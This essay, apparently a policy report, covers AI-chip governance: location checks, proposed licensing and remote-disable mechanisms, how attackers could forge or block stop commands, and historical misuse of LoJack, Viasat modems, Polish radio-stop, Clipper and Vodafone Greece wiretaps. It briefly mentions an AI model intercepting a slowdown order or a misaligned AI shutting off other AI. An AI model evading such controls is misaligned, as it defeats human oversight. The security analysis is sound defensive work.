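The larger estimate is better for planning because a network with few landmarks is easier to deceive. Even that amount is small compared with the smuggling the network is meant to disrupt. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled to China in 2024. At those prices, even the most expensive network would cost about as much each year as 250 to 350 smuggled chips. However, neither cost estimate clearly includes investigators' salaries or the cost of defending the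 database.

CSET recommends that BIS let companies try different methods during a testing period before it decides whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest such as Nvidia checking on its own customers.

Security is another reason to separate the roles. Nvidia can sign firmware that its chips will accept. If it also ran the landmarks and the database, an intruder who got into one system might find a way into the others. An independent operator would need only the chips' public numbers and a list of expected locations. Someone who broke into its servers could steal that list or falsify the results, but would not get the keys needed to change the chips' firmware.

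## Proposals for chips that can be switched off remotely

Remote disable could stop whoever has a missing chip from using it, while a location check can only show that the chip is missing. The Chip Security Act doesn't require a disable function, and in April 2026 Ansari still described hardware enforcement as largely theoretical, but researchers have published several designs since 2024. In most of them, the chip stops by itself unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. To disable it, an attacker only has to block the renewals and doesn't need to send a command.

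### The main designs

In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence from the maker or a regulator. CNAS compared the licence to the product key that unlocks paid software. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, published the same month, described offline licensing that works in much the same way. It also described a "fixed set", which would limit how many chips could work together.

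The 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) propose an extra processor, housed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that could disable the chip if its licence were not renewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable way to switch off the chip, because its owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop. The extra processor could also block the chip if its owner had not installed a firmware update for, say, three months.

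*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as some of the chip's additions. Its allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls with every operation. To add to the allowance, the block produces a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and sends it back as a licence, and the block then increases its allowance. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

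A newer proposal, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), describes controls that would restrict a GPU's memory system while it is running, slowing the chip without stopping it. Unlike the licensing schemes, these controls could be activated from outside by a signed trigger from a trusted authority.

Some advocates want to use these features on a much larger scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents flexHEG, offline licensing and fixed sets as possible parts of a worldwide system for pausing AI development. If most of the world's AI chips depended on such a system, an attack on it could affect most of them.

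### What the designers say about outsiders

CNAS defines an adversary as anyone trying to circumvent or compromise a mechanism. That could include an outside saboteur, but its main example is enforcing export controls against a chip's holder. It maintains that on-chip governance doesn't need insecure "back doors". It also recommends that the US government pay outsiders to find flaws, and test the features in easier settings before relying on them in places like China.

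One of Petrie's explicit goals is that nobody should be able to use the security blocks for sabotage, whether by stopping legitimate work, stealing data or manipulating results. However, both attackers in the threat model, a secret billion-dollar project and a state, are trying to unlock chips. The paper deals with outages mainly in a short table of attacks on the licensing system, which covers stolen keys, deleted keys and network disruption.

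*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that states might plant backdoors in the flexHEG system to sabotage AI chips. A signal or timer could shut the chips down, or the system could introduce small errors that slow a rival's research. The paper compares the second method to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

Ma and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI model or a person might try to intercept or block the slowdown order. They require cryptographic validation of the order, but leave the details to earlier work on kill switches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours building an off-switch, lists the security of the switch as an open research question. The dangers it names are human hackers and a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI activity.

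### Forging a command to stop

Suppose a regulator can stop every chip of one model by sending a signed message, and all the chips trust the same key. An attacker tricks an administrator of the signing service into revealing a password. The key is probably in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key. But the attacker doesn't need a copy of the key if the stolen account can use the module to sign messages.

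The attacker gets a signature on an order to stop every chip, and then must deliver the order to the chips. If the chips regularly collect messages from the regulator's server, the attacker puts the order there. Otherwise the attacker must also break into the operators' networks. Each chip that receives the order checks the signature, finds it valid and stops.

One successful attack on the regulator's signing service could affect every connected chip that trusts its key. Petrie's calculations assume a fleet of a million chips, and a forged order could stop all of them when they next collected their messages. The victims would mostly be honest customers, since smugglers would keep their chips offline. To restart the chips, the regulator would have to regain control of the signing service and send a new order, assuming the forged one had done no permanent damage.

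A licensing system is less exposed to forgery. Someone who steals the licensing key can keep unauthorised chips running, which helps smugglers but doesn't stop anyone else's work. However, the thief could also disable other people's chips if licences carried instructions. Petrie and Aarne suggest, for example, that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version that the chip may run. An attacker who could sign licences might specify a version that doesn't exist, and any chip that accepted the licence would stop running. It would be safer for the chip to use up its existing allowance first, so that its operator had some warning.

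### Blocking the renewals

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, each licensed for up to seven days of normal use. A ransomware gang breaks into the licensing authority and encrypts its servers. The gang can't issue licences because it doesn't have the signing key, but the authority can no longer issue them either.

If the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread, about 14,000 stop each day, and all of them have stopped after a week. Large jobs would fail sooner. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and a job of that size would lose about 2,300 chips on the first day. The company could protect itself by renewing every licence daily, so that each chip always had at least six days left.

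The number of chips this attack can stop depends on its target. If the attacker floods one data centre's internet connection, only that data centre is at risk, and it can send its requests another way. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand. Each chip's requests total about 10 kB, so the requests for all 100,000 chips would fit in 1 GB. But if the attacker has disabled the authority, every chip that depends on it will eventually stop, and a second route won't help.

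Geofencing has a similar weakness if chips must regularly receive replies from a landmark server. Whoever controls the landmarks could stop a particular chip by not replying to its requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests making the requests anonymous or letting chips accept replies from several states' landmarks.

Restarting the servers would make a blockage much worse. In Petrie's main design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, and it produces new random numbers when it restarts, so the operator can't keep spare licences for an emergency. An intruder who controlled the servers' management controllers could restart all 100,000 chips on the first day, and they would stay off until the authority could sign licences again. An ordinary power cut during the blockage would have the same effect. Without the licensing system, the chips would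 probably be back within minutes of a restart.

The worst case is the permanent loss of the licensing key. Petrie's design hardwires the matching public key into the chip, so the authority can't send out a replacement. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop working for good once their allowances ran out. An attacker who stole the last copy could demand almost any price for it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which makes losing every copy much less likely but also gives thieves more copies to target.

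The thousands of security blocks don't help against these attacks. Petrie argues that they reverse attackers' usual advantage, because someone trying to unlock a chip has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging it. But a saboteur needs to interfere with only a few, because the chip's results are wrong if even a few blocks stop doing their part of the work. Petrie also suggests mixing several block designs in each chip in case one has a flaw. This makes the chip harder to unlock, but a fault in any of the designs could stop the chip from working.

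### Requiring several signatures

The flexHEG papers propose splitting control among several parties. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which a chip accepts a firmware update only if at least *k* of *n* listed parties have signed it. Their sample code counts each party once, so a thief can't use one stolen key to supply several of the required signatures. The same rule could apply to stop commands or licences.

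Suppose there are five signers, each with an independent 5% chance of compromise over some period. If the chip needs three signatures, an attacker must control at least three signers. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. With one signer it would be 5%, so the rule cuts the risk of a forged command by a factor of about 43.

To block renewals, the attacker only has to stop enough signers from signing. Under the three-of-five rule, that also takes three signers, because the remaining two can't issue a licence. The table shows how the risk changes with the rule, assuming that an attacker who compromises a signer can either use its key or take it out of service.

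| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that an attacker can forge a message | Chance that an attacker can block all genuine messages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Four | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A stop command should therefore need many signatures. If the signers are unavailable, nobody can order a shutdown, but the chips keep working. A licence renewal should need few, because chips stop working if too few signers approve it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the part of the flexHEG series about international agreements, suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would weaken enforcement, since any one of those states could keep smuggled chips running.

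The same paper uses different thresholds for firmware. All the approving states would have to sign a change to the rules, but a majority could extend the current firmware when it was about to expire. The majority threshold would prevent a single state from disabling every chip by refusing to sign an extension.

The 0.12% figure holds only if the signers are compromised independently of each other. If all five use the same software, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw giving control of all of them, the risk of a forged command rises to about 1.1%. To avoid sharing flaws, the signers would need different suppliers, software and staff, which would make the system more expensive and harder to test.

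The blocking figures are probably too low as well, because taking a server offline is easier than stealing its key. If each signer had a 20% chance of being offline when an operator needed it, the chance of at least three being offline at once would be 5.8%.

Licensing also makes it hard for signers to check what they are signing. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block each day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and under a three-of-five rule at least three signers would have to sign each one. Software would have to sign them automatically, with the keys in constant use. Stop commands, by contrast, should be rare enough for officials in several countries to read each one before signing.

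### Other safeguards and their costs

**Separate keys for each batch.** Petrie recommends giving each batch of chips its own key to limit the damage if one is stolen. If a million chips were split evenly among 20 keys, one forged command would reach 50,000 of them. A customer whose cluster came from a single batch could still lose all of it, and if all 20 keys are stored in the same building, one break-in may expose them all. Separate keys also cost more to manage, and in Petrie's main design each new key would require a change to the chip's physical layout.

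A chip could report a stop command and wait a week before obeying it, which would give the operator time to ask the authority whether the command was genuine. The authority would need a separate key for cancelling commands, because otherwise an attacker who could issue them might also control the cancellations. A licence that lasts several days gives a similar warning. However, the delay also applies to genuine orders, so a smuggler could keep using the chips, or a dangerous training run could continue, for another week.

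Shorter licences let an authority act faster but make more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that nothing could leak out of a secure data centre. A one-way link wouldn't be enough for Petrie's later design, because its random numbers have to leave the data centre before the licences can come in.

**A local override.** The flexHEG papers propose a limited override, a set of computations that the chip will always allow. A complete override would make the off-switch useless against smugglers. The set might include any computation on a small enough cluster, or running models that the authorities have already approved. A blocked renewal might then stop owners from training new models but leave existing services running. I think this is the most useful of these safeguards for ordinary customers,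 but it would be difficult to get right. Nobody could force owners to install a fix if the permanent rules contained a security flaw, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous years later.

**Public logs.** A public record of every stop command would let operators and researchers spot one that the authority hadn't meant to issue. It would work best if commands took effect after a delay, since otherwise the chips might stop before anyone read the log. Anyone can confirm that an authority has signed something by checking the signature, but Petrie and Aarne point out that proving it has not signed something is harder and would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. Competitors and spies could also learn from a detailed log whose chips the authority had targeted.

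Ma and colleagues propose slowing chips down instead of shutting them off, because a full shutdown would also disrupt harmless work. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU, their controls cut performance by up to 80%. Some controls affect one kind of work much more than another. For example, adding delay to the chip's shared cache slowed answer generation by 80% but had almost no effect on prompt processing.

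Slowing a chip down instead of switching it off would make a forged command less destructive, but an 80% cut in speed would still turn a ten-day job into a fifty-day one. A smaller cut might go unnoticed for some time, because engineers at large data centres are used to problems. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. The chip should at least alert its operator when somebody has slowed it down.

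As a further low-cost safeguard, the flexHEG design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the tamper response completely separate from the extra processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. An attacker who took over the processor could stop the chip but couldn't use the tamper response to destroy it.

### Would the same hardening protect owners?

Some designers argue that chip owners would get better security in return. CNAS says its security module would force users to install patches for known flaws. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says the research should help protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. O'Gara and colleagues write that hardware for checking and limiting how chips are connected could help prevent theft of weights and training data.

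Many of these security benefits are real, but owners could have the same protections without a licence requirement. A thief may need to break into only one device to copy a valuable model, so encrypted links between chips would help, as would a case that erases the device's keys when a rogue employee opens it. Stronger firmware checks would make it harder to install malicious code. Nvidia and Amazon were already adding encryption because customers wanted to protect their models and data, as the flexHEG papers describe. The benefits are a good reason to harden chips, but they don't show that adding an off-switch makes a chip safer.

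Forced patching is a stronger argument because it does depend on the power to stop a chip. Some owners put off updates for months, which leaves their chips open to known attacks. If chips stopped running on old firmware, these owners would have to update. But an operator who suspected that an update was malicious could refuse it only until the current version expired. Three months is probably long enough to test an update on a few machines first. A deadline of a few days, which an urgent flaw might justify, would push operators to install the update everywhere at once.

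None of this hardening would protect the licensing authority's own keys, servers or staff. The flexHEG processor might also make spying easier, because it would be able to read all the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip and, in some versions, the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne sensibly want its design to be open source so that outsiders can check it for backdoors, but an intruder who found a flaw could still copy the models that the hardening was meant to protect. Petrie's security blocks carry less of this risk because each one handles only a small part of the chip's work, but they do nothing to protect the owner's data.

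CNAS has proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. The prize would help owners sooner, and it doesn't require an off-switch.

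## Tracking and remote-control features that attackers took over

Nobody has deployed the off-switches that researchers have proposed for AI chips, so there are no attacks on them to study. But laptops, satellite modems and trains have had comparable features for years, and attackers have misused all three. Only the satellite attackers broke into the operator's control system. The others used easier methods. The laptop attackers altered a copy of a tracking program, and the people who stopped trains imitated a radio signal.

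### LoJack, a tracking program that trusted any server

LoJack for Laptops, previously called Computrace, helps owners recover stolen computers. It can remotely find a laptop, lock it and delete its files. Many manufacturers ship laptops with part of LoJack already in the firmware, ready for the owner to activate, because a thief may wipe or replace the disk.

*LoJax* (2018), a report by the Slovak security company ESET, explains how the version from around 2008 worked. When the laptop started, the firmware put a program called the "small agent" onto the Windows disk. The agent contacted a server at Absolute Software, LoJack's maker, and downloaded the full tracking program. To keep the agent small, Absolute gave it few functions of its own and let the server read and write the agent's memory. The server could therefore make the laptop run any code, and the agent did not check that the server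 was Absolute's.

In 2014, Vitaly Kamluk and Sergey Belov of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, unpacked a new Asus laptop at a conference, intercepted its unencrypted messages and answered in place of Absolute's server. They then switched on the camera and wiped the machine, according to Kaspersky's *Beware of Vulnerable Anti-Theft Applications* (2014). An attacker could try this from the same local network, or by tampering with the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

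Securelist's *Absolute Computrace Revisited*, Kaspersky's full technical report, estimated that the agent might be active on more than 2 million computers. Some owners told Kaspersky they had never turned it on, and Absolute's support staff could not find those machines' serial numbers in their database. Kaspersky never worked out who had activated them. It is also unclear how common this was, because the researchers checked more than 150 laptop configurations in shops and found the agent running on only one, which a customer had returned. They saw no evidence of attacks. Absolute disputed the report, referring to "perceived vulnerabilities" in a reply quoted in *FAQ on Absolute Computrace case* (Paganini, 2014).

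### The altered agent and the malware that copied LoJack

Evidence of real misuse came four years later, when Arbor Networks, NETSCOUT's security division, found five copies of the small agent that contacted attackers' servers instead of Absolute's. NETSCOUT's *Lojack Becomes a Double-Agent* (2018) reported that their code was otherwise identical to that of genuine copies. Changing the server was easy because the agent stored the address in its own file, obscured only by a trivial one-byte encoding, and didn't check it for changes. At first, only two to nine of the roughly 60 antivirus programs that scanned each copy flagged it, because many of them already ignored LoJack.

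Arbor attributed the altered agents with moderate confidence to Fancy Bear, a hacking group that the US government has linked to Russian espionage. ESET, which calls the group Sednit, was more confident because it found the group's other tools on most of the affected machines, though it does not attribute hacking groups to countries. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

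These attackers seem to have installed their own altered copies of LoJack rather than hijacked copies that people were already using. Absolute said they had modified a version from 2008 and that no customers were affected. Neither Arbor nor ESET knew for certain how the altered copies reached their victims, but ESET thought one of the group's existing backdoors had probably installed them. If so, LoJack gave the group a way to stay on computers it had already entered, using a program that security software tended to trust. The live takeover that Kaspersky demonstrated is a more serious threat to ordinary users, but none of these reports describes criminals or spies carrying one out.

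ESET then found that the group had also written its own firmware malware, which copied LoJack's method of reinstalling itself from the firmware. It did not use LoJack's firmware module and would have worked on a laptop that had never had LoJack. This malware is easy to confuse with the group's earlier attack, partly because ESET calls both LoJax.

| | Genuine LoJack, about 2008 | Altered agent | Firmware malware |
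|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Firmware and Windows disk | Windows disk | Firmware, which wrote the altered agent to the disk |
| Server it contacted | Absolute's | The attackers' | The attackers', through the altered agent |
| Could it survive a new hard drive? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Known use by the group | None | Several organisations, from early 2017 or before | At least one computer |

The group installed the malware with a tool that copied the computer's firmware, added a malicious module and wrote the result back. The tool worked only on fairly old or badly configured machines. Secure Boot, the standard protection on PCs, would not have helped, because it relies on the firmware being trustworthy. ESET wrote that Intel's Boot Guard, which uses the hardware to verify the firmware, would have stopped the infected computer from starting. The victim had to rewrite the firmware or replace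 the motherboard to remove the malware.

The small agent was easy to misuse because it accepted commands from any server and could run anything the server sent. The main chip proposals avoid this combination. A fake landmark server could only request a signature from a chip, and directing a licensed chip to a different server would at most cause an outage. Secure boot should also keep a malicious module out of the chip's firmware, but the ordinary processors in the machine that hosts the chip have separate firmware that needs its own protection.

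Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence more closely resembles the altered agent. An intruder who already controlled a server could install a modified copy that reports to someone else. At a cloud company that must run the software, nobody would be surprised to see it on a server, sending data out every minute. Operators should therefore compare the installed program with Nvidia's published version rather than simply tell their security tools to ignore it.

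Given the unexplained activations that Kaspersky reported, if every chip shipped with a dormant tracking or licensing function, an owner would need a reliable way to see whether someone had turned it on.

### How intruders disabled Viasat's modems

An internet provider needs to manage the modems in its customers' homes, for instance to update their software. The US company Viasat did this for its KA-SAT satellite service through a management network in Italy, which a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat ran on Viasat's behalf. In early 2022 the service had 110,000 to 120,000 modems in Europe and the Middle East.

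On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an intruder tried to log in to the virtual private network (VPN) that administrators used to reach these systems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reported that several attempts failed before one set of credentials worked. The article relied on a 2023 conference talk by Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer. Viasat had initially blamed a misconfigured VPN appliance, but Colaluca said the company still did not know how the intruder got in and had considered whether an insider was involved.

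The intruder reached servers that showed how many modems were online, and a few hours later got into another server that delivered software updates. From about 04:15 UTC on 24 February, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over roughly 45 minutes. They could not reconnect because someone had overwritten key data in their memory. Colaluca put the total at 40,000 to 45,000 modems, between a third and two-fifths of all those on the network.

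Viasat's accounts of how this happened are not entirely consistent. Its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) said the attacker used "legitimate, targeted management commands", and that there was no evidence that anyone had misused the normal update process. But according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, Colaluca later said access to the update server let the intruder deliver a wiper, a program that destroys data. DEF CON's summary of another Viasat talk, *Defending KA-SAT*, also describes malware on the modems.

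The management commands may have made the modems install the malware. Reversemode's *VIASAT incident* (2022), an independent analysis of a damaged modem and a working one, found a function that let the management server install and run any program on a modem without a signature check. The analyst did not claim that the attackers had used it. Either way, the commands were "legitimate" only in the sense that the modems accepted them.

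The attackers also tried to stop the modems from reconnecting. They flooded Viasat's servers with traffic from other modems on the network, at one point sending more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. This left the servers too busy to reconnect modems that had lost their connection. When Viasat blocked this traffic, the attackers switched to keeping particular modems offline. Their network attacks went on for several weeks.

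In May 2022, Germany, the EU and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the KA-SAT cyberattack. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) said the apparent aim was to disrupt Ukrainian communications on the day of the invasion. The EU declaration, quoted in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), said the attack came an hour before the invasion. The attack knocked most active KA-SAT modems in Ukraine offline, along with many in countries that were not at war.

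### Why the German wind turbines kept turning

The German manufacturer Enercon used KA-SAT to monitor wind turbines remotely. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reported that the outage affected 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts.

The turbines kept generating power. Enercon said in its first statement, reposted by the wind-industry site Evwind, that they could regulate themselves in automatic mode. Grid operators could still reduce their output, according to the company's April update in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Enercon mainly lost the ability to spot and fix faults remotely. Many wind farms had no backup connection, and reconnecting just over 95% of the affected turbines took until 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. Enercon fitted new satellite modems at some sites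 and used mobile networks at others.

The turbines needed the satellite link for maintenance but could run without it. If each one had required a weekly licence from Enercon over the same link, all 5,800 could have stopped within a week. A chip that only reports its location would likewise keep running if it lost its connection, though its reports would go missing and a regulator might ask why. If the chip depended on licences, it could stop working once its current licence expired.

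Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by 30 March 2022. A factory reset could restore the damaged modems, but Viasat judged that sending new ones was the most efficient way to get many customers back online. It also moved the service to new infrastructure. Recovering from a comparable attack would be easier for an AI data centre in one respect, because its staff could work on thousands of chips in one building.

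### What the Viasat attack implies for a chip off-switch

The modems were vulnerable because they accepted commands from whoever controlled the management network, and those commands could disable them. A kill switch in an AI chip would, by definition, also allow the chip to be disabled by command. Whether the chip would accept that command from anyone who controlled the management network would depend on where the authority kept its signing key.

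If the signing key were on a separate system, an intruder who took over only the servers that deliver commands couldn't produce a valid command. But if administrators could reach the signing system through the same VPN, the intruder might get signatures too, unless each command needed several independent signers.

A signature check on new software would probably have stopped the modems from running the wiper, at least if the signing key was stored out of the intruder's reach. But it might not have stopped the intruder from misusing a destructive command already built into the modems' software. A kill switch is such a command, so secure boot, which relies on signature checks, offers little protection against its misuse.

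A similar flood of requests could disrupt a licensing scheme. Chips that use Petrie's security blocks need new licences after a restart. An attacker who restarted these chips and then flooded the licensing servers would be doing roughly what the attackers did to Viasat's modems. Viasat's experience suggests such an attack could continue for weeks, unless the authority could deliver licences by another route.

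The management controllers in AI servers already create something like Viasat's problem within a single fleet. A remote-disable system would add more risk if it connected fleets that are otherwise separate. If a hundred cloud companies each manage their own chips, an intruder normally has to break into every company to disable them all. A single national off-switch would remove that protection unless its designers divided it into sections. The KA-SAT attack hit one consumer-oriented section of the network, and Viasat's directly managed government and aviation customers on the same satellite kept their service.

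Colaluca considered parts of the attack very sophisticated but thought Viasat could probably have mitigated the simpler parts with slightly better security practices. Whoever ran a chip off-switch would have to maintain those practices for as long as the chips were in use.

### Poland's radio-stop signal

Polish trains have an emergency system called radio-stop. Its signal stops every train in range whose radio is on the same frequency. Ireneusz Merchel, the head of the state track operator PKP PLK, said the system had prevented many dangerous incidents, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. But the signal is analogue and the trains can't check who sent it, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can stop them.

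Someone did this near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, on the night of 25 August 2023. The false signals delayed more than 20 train services, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Between the signals, the radios carried the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. More incidents followed around the country, and the following Tuesday false signals stopped 25 trains in four provinces before 1 p.m.

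PKP PLK said that false stops typically delayed passenger trains by between less than a minute and a little over ten minutes. Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn* described two incidents in the Białystok area, in the north-east, that each stopped five trains. In the first, the trains were moving again within minutes. Merchel acknowledged that false signals had been fairly common before, but said the scale of the new series needed explaining.

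Police arrested a 29-year-old police officer and his 24-year-old acquaintance over the Białystok incidents. A court detained them for three months, and the force dismissed the officer, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). The anthem and the speech suggest that whoever stopped the trains near Szczecin supported Russia or wanted people to think so. They don't show that the Russian state was involved, and different people may have been responsible in different places.

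Radio-stop was easy to misuse because it acted on a signal from anyone. The main designs for stopping chips by command avoid this flaw because the chip would check a signature first. Attackers also shouldn't be able to reuse an old command if the designers include a random number or a counter.

Some other features are closer to radio-stop because they respond to events that nobody can cryptographically sign. A tamper alarm might respond to an unusual temperature or voltage, but the chip can't distinguish a thief with a drill from an intruder who has taken over the cooling system. A licensed chip also can't determine why a renewal hasn't arrived. Radio-stop lacks authentication because a warning has to work immediately in an emergency. Designers of tamper alarms face a similar trade-off, but a false alarm that erased a chip's keys would take much longer to undo than a train's unplanned stop.

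### Still unfixed in 2025

PKP PLK promised in August 2023 to speed up the replacement of its analogue radios. Merchel estimated the total cost at about 200 million zloty (roughly $50 million), most of which the train companies would pay because every operator had to change its equipment.

Sixteen months later the work was far from complete. The Polish Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) told a member of parliament that PKP PLK had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could use a harder-to-fake signal. The company planned to start studying such a signal during 2025. The ministry said that Poland could turn off the analogue system completely only once a digital network was running. That network covered about 1,600 km of track, and the current project was meant to cover about 13,800 km. PKP PLK was in mediation with its contractor over the schedule, and the ministry could not give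 a completion date.

On 3 April 2025 officers in Wrocław arrested a man as he was trying to stop another train by exploiting a weakness that had been in the national news since 2023. They found radios and other equipment for transmitting on railway channels. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a statement from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), said that such incidents had been happening in the region since March 2024. Catching him took more than a year and cooperation between the agency, military counterintelligence, cybercrime police, railway guards and the telecoms regulator.

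Chipmakers could fix a flaw in firmware or in a monitoring program much faster than this, by sending an update to every data centre within days. A stolen licensing key in Petrie's design would be more like the railway's problem, because existing chips can't accept a new key. The authority would have to either replace the chips or keep relying on a compromised key.

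## Government access systems that outsiders broke or used

Foreign spies have also used some of the systems built to give governments access to communications equipment. Nvidia cites one government access system, the Clipper chip, as a warning against kill switches. Of the four cases here, Clipper supports Nvidia's argument least, because the known attack on it helped its users escape surveillance. Intruders did much more harm in the other three cases, which involved telephone exchanges in Greece, network equipment from the US company Juniper, and American phone networks.

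### Clipper: a backdoor that users could shut

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In April 1993 the government offered to let them freely export products that used the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls but let the government decrypt them. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that AT&T had already announced a telephone encryption device without such access. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices.

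The method was called key escrow, meaning that the government kept a copy of each chip's key. A call worked roughly like this:

1. The two telephones agreed on a temporary key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of that key with its own permanent key. It put the result into a 128-bit package, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), along with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It then encrypted the whole package with a key that all the chips shared.
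3. The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call until it had a valid LEAF.
4. Police with a warrant could intercept the LEAF, read the serial number and take it to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one share of the chip's permanent key, and the two shares together unlocked the call.

The third step was weak because the receiving chip didn't have the other chip's permanent key, so it could not check whether the LEAF contained the key for the call. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random LEAFs until one passed, which would take about 65,536 attempts, or 11 minutes at 100 attempts a second. With a 64-bit checksum, it would have taken almost 6 billion years at the same rate.

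Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found this by experimenting with a sample card from the National Security Agency (NSA), and published the finding in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). A modified device could make strongly encrypted calls to ordinary Clipper phones with a LEAF that was useless to the police.

None of this let an outsider listen to anyone. Karn (1994) pointed out in a mailing-list post, *Re: Black Eye for NSA, NIST, and Denning*, that the attack gave no insight into how to break Clipper's cipher. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, insisted that Clipper had still met its basic aim of secure communications that police could tap. The claim about security was fair, but police could no longer be sure of tapping someone who wanted to avoid it.

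The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes another trick, in which a caller sends somebody else's LEAF so that police who decrypt it identify the wrong phone. This could have implicated an innocent person, much like a false accusation of diverting chips, though the signed replies in a location check make such impersonation harder.

Nvidia wrote in its 2025 statement that researchers had found flaws in Clipper that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". This is misleading, because Blaze sent data to the chip through its normal interface, and it was the chip's user who benefited. Nvidia also said that Clipper created centralised vulnerabilities, which is a better argument. Blaze considers the database of keys a fundamental problem that a longer checksum would not have solved, though he doesn't report that anyone broke into it. Nvidia's third claim, that the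 backdoor undermined users' confidence, is also reasonable, but Clipper had an economic problem too, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free.

Clipper is therefore good evidence that people will get around a control on a device they own. That is a concern for anyone hoping to use chip tracking to catch smugglers, but Clipper provides little evidence about whether criminals could take over a control on someone else's device.

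### Vodafone Greece: intruders who ran their own wiretaps

Starting in August 2004, intruders used a built-in access function to tap about 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone Greece network, including those of the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, is the fullest technical account and is based on parliamentary testimony and other records.

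Vodafone's exchanges came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose wiretapping system had two parts. One part, inside the exchange, copied a call and sent the copy to a police line. The other was a management program in which staff entered each court order. An auditor could compare the orders with the active taps to find any unauthorised ones.

Vodafone hadn't bought the management program, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying function. Phone companies normally had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for what they needed to activate that function, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006).

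The intruders wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code to operate it themselves. They installed this software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, and in a fourth that October. Ericsson had designed the exchanges to accept changes without restarting, so nobody noticed an interruption. When a target made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the call to one of 14 "shadow" mobile phones that the intruders had registered.

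The intruders hid their software by keeping its list of tapped numbers in its own area of memory and altering the command that showed which programs were running. They could switch off the log by typing an innocuous command followed by six spaces. Even if Vodafone had owned the management program, an ordinary audit might have missed the taps, because the intruders' list wasn't in either of the places an auditor would compare. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest keeping logs on a separate computer that rogue software in the exchange can't change.

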